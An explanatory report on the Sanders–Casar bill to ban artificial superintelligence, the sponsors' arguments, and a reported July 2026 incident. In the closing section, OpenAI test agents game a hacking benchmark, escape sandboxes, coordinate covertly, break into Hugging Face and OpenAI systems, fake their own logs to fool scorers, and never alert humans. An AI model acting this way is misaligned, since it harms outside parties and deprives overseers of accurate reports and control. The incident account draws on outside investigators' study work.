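# Sanders and Casar's public case for banning superintelligence, September–October 2026

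## The bill and its two sponsors

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would permanently outlaw artificial intelligence more capable than people and halt work on the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules for them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026 and introduced it on September 23 (S. 5493 in the Senate). Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

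Sanders, who is 85, is an independent senator from Vermont and has twice run for president. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) reported in Politico's *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that he was the first member of Congress to call for a moratorium on building the data centers that power AI. In March 2026 he turned that call into a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In June he proposed a sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, to be financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Casar is a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the party's organized left wing in Congress. Earlier in 2026 he urged Democrats to become "AI populists" who side with working people against the billionaires who stand to gain from the technology.

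Those earlier proposals dealt with buildings and money. The data-center bill would have stopped construction until Congress passed an AI safety law, but it did not detail what that law should contain. The September bill is much closer to being that law. It covers which AI systems a company may build, who must approve them, and what happens to people who break these rules.

On September 3 the sponsors issued a one-page summary and a press release, but had no finished bill to show. The press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called the legislation "forthcoming". Some outlets missed this, including MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, which reported that Sanders had introduced the bill that day. The text came twenty days later, and the sponsors gave it first to the Associated Press. The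 AP's article, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), described the main provisions. The bill still had no number that afternoon. The wording of the ban had changed since September 3.

### Superintelligence, agents and sandboxes

Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks. Some researchers define it more strictly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, reserves the word for AI "smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Both definitions place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that equals human reasoning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) treated both superintelligence and AGI as theoretical, but AGI's status was already in dispute. On the day Sanders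 announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on September 22 that he would rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. A week later he ordered federal agencies to use the new name. *AI by any other name?*, a legal analysis by the lawyer Dickey, notes that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Sanders and Casar use "superintelligence" in its older and much narrower sense. Under Trump's definition, the title of their bill would seem to outlaw every AI product in the country.

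The term "AI agent" comes up constantly in the sponsors' case. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to a computer). If someone asks about a flaw in a program, a chatbot gives an answer, while an agent can run the program, read the error, change a line, and run it again, continuing for hours with nobody watching each step. This makes agents useful, but it also means that a mistaken or unwanted choice early on can have consequences before anyone notices.

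Developers therefore test agents in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to keep them away from the internet and other machines. A sandbox is software, and it fails if people set it up wrongly or if the agent finds a gap in it. The September 3 press release describes one such failure, in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI found their own way onto the internet and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. The failure came to light in July.

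### What the ban covers

Sanders and Casar described the superintelligence they wanted to ban in several ways, and the descriptions do not cover the same systems. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it in two parts, one about ability and one about danger. The press release issued the same day used looser wording, and Sanders's post on X used different wording from both. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, closely paraphrased the text of the bill as introduced.

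| Source | Test of ability | Test of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, September 3 | Capabilities that "match or exceed" human ones over a broad range of domains or tasks, or a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level | Able to plan and carry out a seizure of power from humanity, for example by toppling or weakening the U.S. government |
| Press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, September 3 | Systems that "surpass human intelligence" | Able to overthrow human governments, or possessing dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
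| Sanders's post, reported by Axios, September 3 | An artificial mind smarter than any human | None |
| Introduced text, paraphrased by Stan, September 23 | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |

The difference between "match or exceed" and "beats" is larger than it looks. Suppose a system translates, writes software and does legal research about as well as a competent professional, but is poor at everything else. Under the summary, it is superintelligent if those three jobs make up "a broad range", because equalling people is enough. Under the introduced text, it is not, because it doesn't outperform people and three jobs are far from most of what people do. Nor is it a mind smarter than any human. The summary's threshold was roughly what the field calls AGI, and the introduced text raised it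 to something closer to superintelligence in the usual sense.

Sanders's phrase also makes clear which humans a system would be measured against, because a mind smarter than any human has to outdo the best of them. The summary refers only to "human cognitive performance", which could mean an average adult's or a leading specialist's, and a system might outperform the average adult long before it outperformed the specialist. A regulator working from the summary would have had to choose between these standards, and the choice could decide whether a product was legal.

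The test of danger is separate. Under it, a system that could plan and carry out the overthrow of a government would be illegal, even if it were mediocre at most tasks and had never tried to overthrow one. Such a capability would be hard to prove because nobody can run the full experiment, so an evaluator would have to infer it from performance on smaller, safer tasks.

### The precursor characteristics

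The ban as introduced covers both superintelligence and systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Without this second category, it would have been fairly narrow. Del Schlangen highlighted the category in a critical article for the libertarian magazine Reason, working from the text of S. 5493. The bill applies the label to any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one, and "deploy" includes use inside the company that built it.

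Schlangen identified two of the six, and Roll Call reported three more:

- the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development;
- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, meaning to give a would-be weapon maker help that brings the design within reach;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
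- the capacity of a system to modify its own functions.

On September 3, the sponsors had also wanted the ban to cover systems able to keep running despite an operator's command to shut down.

Weapons uplift and hacking, both on the list, are dangerous whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, so a lawmaker with no interest in superintelligence might still want to restrict them. Automated AI research belongs on the list because it is the first step of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. If that loop ran quickly, a system safely below the superintelligence line in one month might produce a successor above it soon afterwards, and a ban that took effect only at the line would come too late. This is the best argument for including precursors in the bill. Yet according to Schlangen's article in Reason, the bill uses the term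 "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

The bill's scope depends heavily on how a court would read individual words. "Greatly" modifies "accelerate" but not "automate", so a system that automated a modest share of AI research might qualify. Deception is also a matter of degree, and a model that bluffs in a card game has in some sense deceived a human. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Even if that is wrong, most developers would be subject to the precursor rule well before their systems met the definition of superintelligence. The rule determines how far the ban reaches more than the bill's title does, and Casar singled it out when he presented the text to reporters.

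### The pause and the new department

The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines, Stan reported, as any system trained on 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10<sup>25</sup> is a one followed by 25 zeros. This kind of threshold is more practical than the tests of ability in that a developer can calculate the number before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it has been built and tested. But computing is only a rough guide to ability, because engineers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number of operations.

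The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no fixed end date. A president who opposed regulation could therefore prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty. Casar stressed that the bill would not stop all AI systems, and said he hopes the technology will bring medical breakthroughs.

In the September 3 summary, the regulator was a "cabinet-level federal agency". By September 23 it had become the Department of Artificial Intelligence, a cabinet department like Defense and Energy. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice. Once the pause ended, a company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit its plans before development began and get final approval before releasing the system to the public.

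The department would also monitor frontier systems, the most capable ones of their time, from development through use. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also gave it the job of supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as shutdown evasion and unauthorized cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built. Supervised removal fits a little awkwardly with the precursor rule, because if a system that can hack is illegal to possess, it is not obvious who may lawfully hold it while engineers remove that ability. Presumably the sponsors intend removal to make such a system legal.

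### Penalties and foreign policy

According to the sponsors' summary, a person who attempts to violate or circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors modelled that term on existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company that does the same would face what they call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution, in which the company loses the charter that gives it legal existence.

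According to Reason, these penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and carry on regardless. This matters particularly for AI because developers train a model and then find out what it can do. An engineer who never wanted a system that could hack, but had good reason to think the next training run might produce one, could face criminal penalties. Supporters of the ban may well see that as its purpose, since a rule against only deliberate violations would excuse the companies that say they cannot predict what their models will do.

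Outside the United States, the bill can only set a goal. It would make it national policy to prevent the development of superintelligence anywhere in the world through international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls, which restrict what American firms may sell to other countries. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would work on the agreements with the State Department. The domestic ban and the pause would bind American developers even if no other country signed an agreement.

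### Where the bill stands

S. 5493 has not become law. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker AI rules. The September 3 announcement named no other lawmakers. Later that month, several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, withheld its support. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that he favored "a more measured approach".

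If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement as a priority for the new Congress, and he thought it might win some Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

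## What Sanders and Casar said, September to December 2026

Sanders and Casar began arguing for the bill the day they announced it, mostly separately. Sanders made his case in his own writing and in speeches, while Casar gave interviews.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Sanders | Newsletter, "Pause AI Development NOW" |
| September 3 | Both | Press release announcing the bill |
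| September 14 | Casar | NPR's *Morning Edition*, with Leila Fadel |
| September 15 | Both | Speeches at the Pro-Human Assembly, Washington |
| September 23 | Both | Introduction of the bill |
| October | Sanders | Column in The Atlantic |
| October 20 | Casar | Interview with Gizmodo, a technology news site |
| November 11 | Casar | *Machine Gods*, a podcast made with NPR |
| December 2 | Sanders | Speech on the Senate floor |

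### The newsletter of September 3

Sanders opened *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) with four lines from a conversation he had recently heard about, including "We should obey collective" and "Go. Sacrifice final now." He asked readers whether heroic soldiers or a loyal friend might have said them, then revealed that the speakers were AI agents.

The lines came from the OpenAI incident that became public in July. Sanders said he was not a computer scientist and was passing on what others had told him. He wrote that after the agents got onto the internet, they hacked into another company and then into OpenAI itself. He stressed that none of the agents had told a human what was happening.

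Sanders wanted to stop the whole industry's most advanced work, and an accident at one company might justify only stricter rules for that company. He therefore argued that virtually every major AI company had admitted it could not fully control the technology. As evidence, he quoted OpenAI's account of the incident, a warning from more than 1,000 scientists at the top AI companies, and remarks by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI.

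He then concluded that if the heads of these companies acknowledge that they are losing control of a dangerous technology, it is irresponsible for society to let them make it more advanced. Readers can follow this argument without knowing how an AI model works, because all the technical judgments come from the people who build the models.

Sanders asked for a pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The companies' admissions most directly support the pause, because a company that can't control its present systems might learn to, and the pause would end once there were rules. His case for a permanent ban came from his definition of superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human and also "capable of operating independently beyond our control". Under that definition, no safety rule could make superintelligence acceptable, because a system that people could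 control would not count as superintelligence.

At the end of the newsletter, Sanders wrote that a superintelligent AI that escaped human control would be "humanity's problem", not just an American or Chinese one. A ban in one country would therefore not be enough, and he wanted the federal government to work to prevent superintelligence everywhere. He also wrote that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future.

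### Food trucks and broken promises

Casar's first statement appeared the same day in the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. He said that superintelligence could put at risk "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans", and that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck". *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (Common Dreams, 2026) used the second remark as its summary. A food truck usually needs a permit and a health inspection before it can sell anything, and the bill would similarly require AI companies to get charters and approvals.

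The press release also cited the companies' own promises. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling its models or delay their release if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI made comparable commitments to "stop development" and "halt further development", respectively. The sponsors said that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments, and that the bill would hold them to what they had said.

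Sanders made the same point in a letter asking Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta to pause. OpenAI had promised to halt if its systems reached a "critical" threshold without strong safeguards. Sanders told the three men that "AI capabilities HAVE reached a critical threshold", so it was time to keep their word. He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the three men did not.

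In the newsletter, Sanders argued that the danger created a duty to stop. In the letter, he started from a duty the companies had already accepted, so the only remaining question was whether the condition they had set was now met. This also made the bill look less radical, because it would enforce a policy the industry had written for itself.

Sanders and Casar were mainly worried about AI acting against its makers' wishes, but in the press release they also warned that people could do harm with AI that follows their instructions. They said AI had recently been used to create new viruses and that this demonstrated it could help someone develop bioweapons that might kill tens of millions of people.

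### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 14 Casar discussed the bill on NPR's morning news program. The segment's title, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (Fadel, 2026), mentions the pause but not the permanent ban. The next day he and Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly at the Marriott Marquis hotel in Washington.

Two days later, In These Times published Sanders's speech as *Bernie Sanders on Why Superintelligent AI Is an Existential Threat*. He discussed many more topics in it than in the newsletter, beginning with harms that people might recognise from their own lives. He said psychologists were worried about isolated young people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, educators about falling reading scores and weaker writing, and political scientists about elections. He also said AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs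 and make it harder for young people to find their first job.

He then told the audience that there was "another even more alarming danger". He said many scientists believe AI could surpass human intelligence, and that if it did, it would escape human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Loss of control had been part of the definition of superintelligence in the newsletter, but in the speech he predicted it as a result of machines becoming smarter than people.

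To show how soon that might be, Sanders compared AI in 2026 with AI in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Back then, he said, AI models could write a short poem, a few tweets and perhaps an essay that sort of made sense. Now they could hack into other computers and create viruses that had never existed before. He called the current technology "the least capable version of AI we will ever have" and asked the audience to imagine what it would be like in five years.

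Sanders then turned to who should make decisions about AI. He said the public had had virtually no input into a technology that was transforming its world. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties, and a handful of the richest people in the world had made almost all the decisions. In what he called a radical suggestion, he said that if AI is going to change everyone's life, the people of the country must make the decisions about it. As a way to do this, he cited his AI American Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would have the public appoint half the board members of AI companies.

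That argument is about authority, and it would apply even if AI were perfectly safe. It does not by itself lead to a ban, because a public that held half the seats on a company's board could vote to keep building. Sanders gave his reasons for stopping in the next part of the speech. He returned to the OpenAI agents and their messages, mentioned similar incidents at Meta and Anthropic, and brought up the new viruses. He also said that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had recently used Anthropic's model Claude to test-fire a guided rocket. He pressed the big technology companies to end any meddling in the midterm elections.

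Some of Sanders's usual allies disliked this kind of speech. Leigh Phillips described the disagreement on September 17 in the Jacobin article *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Many on the left call such warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power and so benefits the companies selling it. Phillips thought the dangers were real and that the left must not ignore them.

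### The introduction of the bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. They now had a legal text to defend, but their broader case had not changed. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quoted a warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people" and an argument that a few chief executives should not "write their own rules" when humanity's future is at stake.

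Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) took its headline from a plainer version of the argument, which fits Sanders's remark in the newsletter that he was not a computer scientist. On this view, deciding how to build a safe AI system takes expertise, but common sense is enough to decide to slow down when the experts themselves are alarmed.

### Casar's interview with Gizmodo

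In October Sanders made his case in a column for The Atlantic, and Casar told Gizmodo how AI had become his main issue. *America Hates AI. Why Aren’t Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026) presents Casar's answers alongside his record. Casar, a 37-year-old former union organizer, had come to AI mostly through economics. His earlier bills would have made AI companies pay for their data centers' electricity, taxed AI developers to support people who lose their jobs to automation, and banned "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to set each customer's price.

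Casar's priorities changed in 2025, when his first child was born. He said that AI "really became the top issue for me" while he was up at night changing diapers and thinking about the future of all children, especially his own. Until then the dangers of unregulated AI had seemed distant to him, but now they felt immediate. While on paternity leave, he wrote to his staff that the office would reorganize its work around three risks: "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction".

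**Mass unemployment** was the oldest of these concerns. Some people in the technology industry accept that AI will replace many workers and propose a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, to support them. Casar told Wright that he had always been skeptical of making mass unemployment "a little bit more tolerable with a small amount of UBI", and that this vision of the future seemed dystopian. His own tax proposal would also give money to displaced workers, but would collect it from the companies whose products displaced them.

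**Mass surveillance** covers what companies and governments can do with personal data once AI can read all of it. Casar's bill on surveillance pricing dealt with companies charging customers more when their data suggests they will pay it. Sanders had said at the Pro-Human Assembly that AI makes it easier to collect and analyze every email, text, website visit and car trip, and that civil libertarians warn the result will be a surveillance state. Much of this information already exists, but no government could employ enough people to go through it all.

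The September bill addresses the risk of **mass destruction**. Casar's statement of September 3 had described this risk as a threat to American lives from "AI systems too powerful to control". The bill's list of precursor characteristics suggests a wider meaning, because it includes help with designing weapons. That meaning would cover a terrorist using an obedient AI model as well as an AI system that nobody can control.

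The ban would address the other two risks only indirectly. A system that outperforms people at most tasks could take most of their jobs, so outlawing it would prevent the most extreme form of mass unemployment. It would do nothing for a translator or call-center worker whose job could be done by an AI system that is still legal, and companies can track their customers without anything close to superintelligence. Casar's earlier bills targeted those more immediate problems.

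### What Casar asked of Democrats

Casar also treated AI as an opportunity for his party. He told Wright that Democrats should "draw a really clear line" and stand with the large majority of Americans who believe AI billionaires are just trying to get rich. He called this morally right and "the right thing for us to do politically right now".

Casar also made a political case for the ban, citing an NBC poll in which 44% of American adults trusted neither party to handle AI responsibly. He reasoned that these people were already worried about AI and needed to be convinced that Democrats would act. A strong, clear stand, he argued, could win the trust of millions.

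Casar first said that Democrats should refuse donations from political groups friendly to the AI industry, such as Leading the Future. A party that took those donations would struggle to present itself as the opponent of AI billionaires. He also wanted Democrats to fill what he called a "leadership gap" on protections against AI, and his bill with Sanders was his most ambitious attempt to do so.

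By November Casar was also looking for a smaller measure. He proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in an interview with *Machine Gods*, a podcast by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Inskeep (2026), in *'Machine Gods' explores the latest developments in the world of AI*, had introduced the show to NPR listeners in September. The hosts promised "AI realism", a course between panic and hype, according to *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026). They also said they would take seriously the industry's warnings that recursive self-improvement was approaching.

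### The shared argument

Neither man set out his case as a formal argument. Put together, their statements amount to something like this:

1. AI is improving very quickly, and within a few years it may do anything that people can do, and do it better.
2. The companies building it cannot fully control the systems they already have.
3. An AI system smarter than people would escape human control and could kill people on an enormous scale.
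4. The companies will not stop by themselves. They promised to and did not, and their owners stand to gain wealth and power by carrying on.
5. When many experts warn of a catastrophe this large, a government should act before it happens and not wait for proof.
6. Decisions that will change everyone's life belong to the public, and not to a few very rich owners.
7. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country, whichever one had built it.

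Congress should therefore pause advanced AI development until safety rules are in place, ban superintelligence permanently, and work for the same ban in other countries.

The parts of the conclusion depend on different premises. The case for a pause depends on the claim that the companies cannot now control their systems, and it weakens if they learn to. A permanent ban requires the stronger claim that people could never control anything smarter than themselves, or at least that nobody should ever take the chance, so someone can consistently accept the pause and reject the ban. The call for international agreements depends on the claim that an escaped system would threaten everyone. The principle that the public should decide explains why Congress and a new department would set the rules, even though the companies could in theory set strict ones themselves.

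Sanders and Casar rely mostly on testimony to support these premises. They cannot check for themselves how well OpenAI controls its agents, so they cite incidents that companies and investigators have reported, and predictions by scientists and executives. The main exception is their argument that the public should decide, which is a claim about democracy that no expert can settle.

### Where the two men differ

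Sanders ranked loss of control as the greatest danger of AI. In his September speech he treated unemployment, surveillance and damage to education as serious, but then told the audience that something worse was coming. Casar listed unemployment, surveillance and destruction together without ranking them, so a voter who doubts that superintelligence is possible could still agree with him about unemployment and surveillance.

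Sanders also described the problem more broadly than Casar did. He talked about humanity, and about a few billionaires making decisions that belong to everyone. He wanted public appointees on the companies' boards as well as a ban. Casar more often described AI as a dangerous product that had escaped ordinary regulation. His comparison with a food truck implies a familiar remedy, in which the government inspects things that could hurt people before anyone sells them.

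They probably differed more in tactics. Sanders, an independent, blamed Congress under both parties. Casar leads a caucus of nearly 100 House members and spent much of the Gizmodo interview on how Democrats could win back voters. His November proposal would keep one part of the September bill in the hope of passing it with some Republican support.

### The "national emergency" speech

Sanders was still asking for the whole bill on December 2. He told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded immediate and bold action from Congress. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quoted him complaining that leading experts warn AI could wipe out humanity, while Congress lets companies develop and deploy it "without even the most basic safeguards".

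Novak (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse*, reported that Sanders had begun citing the November elections, in which he said 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit data center construction. Sanders also cited other countries' warnings about AI-assisted cyberattacks and recent disruptions to American air travel, banking and email. Novak noted that nobody had directly linked many of those disruptions to attacks by AI agents, though they were often related to efforts to patch systems before such attacks.

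Sanders expected his critics to call him an alarmist. "I am not a Luddite," he said, and he agreed that AI could benefit healthcare and scientific research if it was under democratic control and had effective safety mechanisms. But he called it "insane" to keep building something that many leading experts say people cannot control.

If Congress did nothing, Sanders argued, the country would be relying on the goodwill, decency and honesty of the multibillionaires who own the major AI companies. He named Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Because he would "be rather safe than sorry", he asked senators to take the scientists' warnings seriously and act before a catastrophe could happen, though he did not say that one was certain.

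## Incident reports: AI agents that broke into other companies' computers

The opening lines of Sanders's newsletter came from a test of hacking skill that OpenAI ran in July 2026. During the test, hundreds of AI agents strayed from their exercises, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data.

On August 26, OpenAI published a detailed technical report, and three outside investigators published their own. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

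### The test and the attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got inside. The instructions allowed no other method. OpenAI turned off its usual safeguards against hacking because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

Many of the tasks were impossible. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. An agent with an impossible task could only give up or cheat, and OpenAI had trained the main model in this test for persistence. That model, a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

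On July 7 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. They had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another, but they all used the same internal store of software. On July 8 some of them discovered they could leave notes for each other there. One agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for ideas, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the message board it had started.

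By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board. They gave themselves names, shared tools, assigned tasks and set up mailboxes. When one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They did not submit it because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool that scorer. OpenAI had never set up the check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag.

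That search led them to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of other test runs. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online, and posted them to the board. The next day agents got inside the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped their own tasks to help. About 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access to some of its systems and copied four private collections of code.

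Most of the agents leading the attack stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

### What the agents seemed to want

AI agents usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they work. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning. They closely examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or infrastructure more generally. Twenty-one expressed a wish to help the other agents. For about 60 of the 100, understanding the scorer seemed to be the main motive.

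OpenAI's simpler explanation was that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the answers. Under both explanations, the agents' goal was to pass a test, which is very different from trying to overthrow a government. But the 66 agents interested in credentials and infrastructure are relevant to Sanders and Casar's fears. Access to other people's computers is useful for almost any goal, so an agent may seek it even when its goal is trivial.

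The agents often recognised that nobody had authorised what they were doing. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

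These findings about motive are less certain than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Those agents sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

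### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble had begun two months before the attack. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first known note for other agents, asking for a missing file |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the software store, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents take administrator control of the store |
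| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–7 | Agents overload the store; OpenAI finds the intrusion, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts an investigation |
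| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The main news in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) was the June 27 alert. Staff had traced the suspicious activity to agents using a message board to move through the network, much the same behavior that led to the attack two weeks later. After Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

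An intrusion into OpenAI's own systems finally made the company look at its agents. On July 19, agents broke out of their restricted environment, took full control of the machine they were running on and moved on to others. In a separate test the same day, agents using a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. They used these to gain administrator control over a group of OpenAI's machines, and opened connections that might have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It reported no effect on customer data or its products.

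OpenAI stopped the test within about a day of the alert, and by July 23 it had shut down almost everything running on the main model's family. People could still stop these agents once they knew what was happening. The company acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and said its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. These events make a strong case for inspecting AI companies, or for pausing them until they can monitor their own tests. They are weaker evidence that nobody could ever control such systems. However, the second test of July 19 shows that stopping one set of agents is not always enough, because the next set may find the first set's tools.

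### Checking the sponsors' account

In the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors wrote of more than 1,000 agents and "tens of thousands of secret messages". Both numbers are right. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, of which about 63,000 were messages. The sponsors were also right that the agents got onto the internet on their own. A few found the way and shared it with the rest, and no human told them to.

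The sponsors were less careful with the quotations. They presented three as examples of the secret messages: one agent's delight at finding the message board, the line about obeying the "collective", and another agent's conclusion that sacrificing itself was rational. All three actually come from the agents' chains of thought, which the other agents could not see. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" while reasoning about whether to go through with an experiment it had promised to run, although the line sounds like an order to a group.

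In the newsletter, Sanders presented the lines he quoted as parts of one conversation. Other agents did send the message "Go. Sacrifice final now" to an agent that was hesitating over an experiment, and that agent then decided that sacrifice was "rational". But the line about obeying the collective came from a different agent, which was considering a different experiment.

An agent that "sacrificed" itself gave up its chance of passing the test, either by ending its run early or by risking damage to its own target, so that the others could learn something. This is a much smaller sacrifice than Sanders's comparison with heroic soldiers suggests, and many of these agents already expected to fail. Their willingness to help still matters for safety, because OpenAI had designed the test for agents working separately and didn't expect one to accept a worse score so that hundreds of others could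 cheat.

Sanders was right that none of the agents had told a human, as far as the investigators could find. He also wrote that the agents hacked into another company and then into OpenAI itself, which simplifies the order of events. Agents took over OpenAI's software store in June, before they attacked Hugging Face, and a different model carried out part of the July 19 intrusion.

**The agents' efforts to cover their tracks** were aimed mostly at automated systems. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. They developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning behind them was about fooling the automated scorer. The agents also thought often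 about getting past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, although some gave malicious material on Hugging Face harmless-looking labels.

OpenAI and the investigators seem to disagree about how well the tampering worked. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found faked output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. They may be describing different logs. The investigators also warned that they might have missed fakes that were harder to spot.

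Sanders and Casar said OpenAI took "nearly two weeks" to discover the breach. That fits the 12 days between July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet, and July 20, when OpenAI linked them to the Hugging Face breach. Counting from the break-in gives nine days. Sanders and Casar could have criticised OpenAI more harshly, because its staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet weeks earlier without recognising how serious it was.

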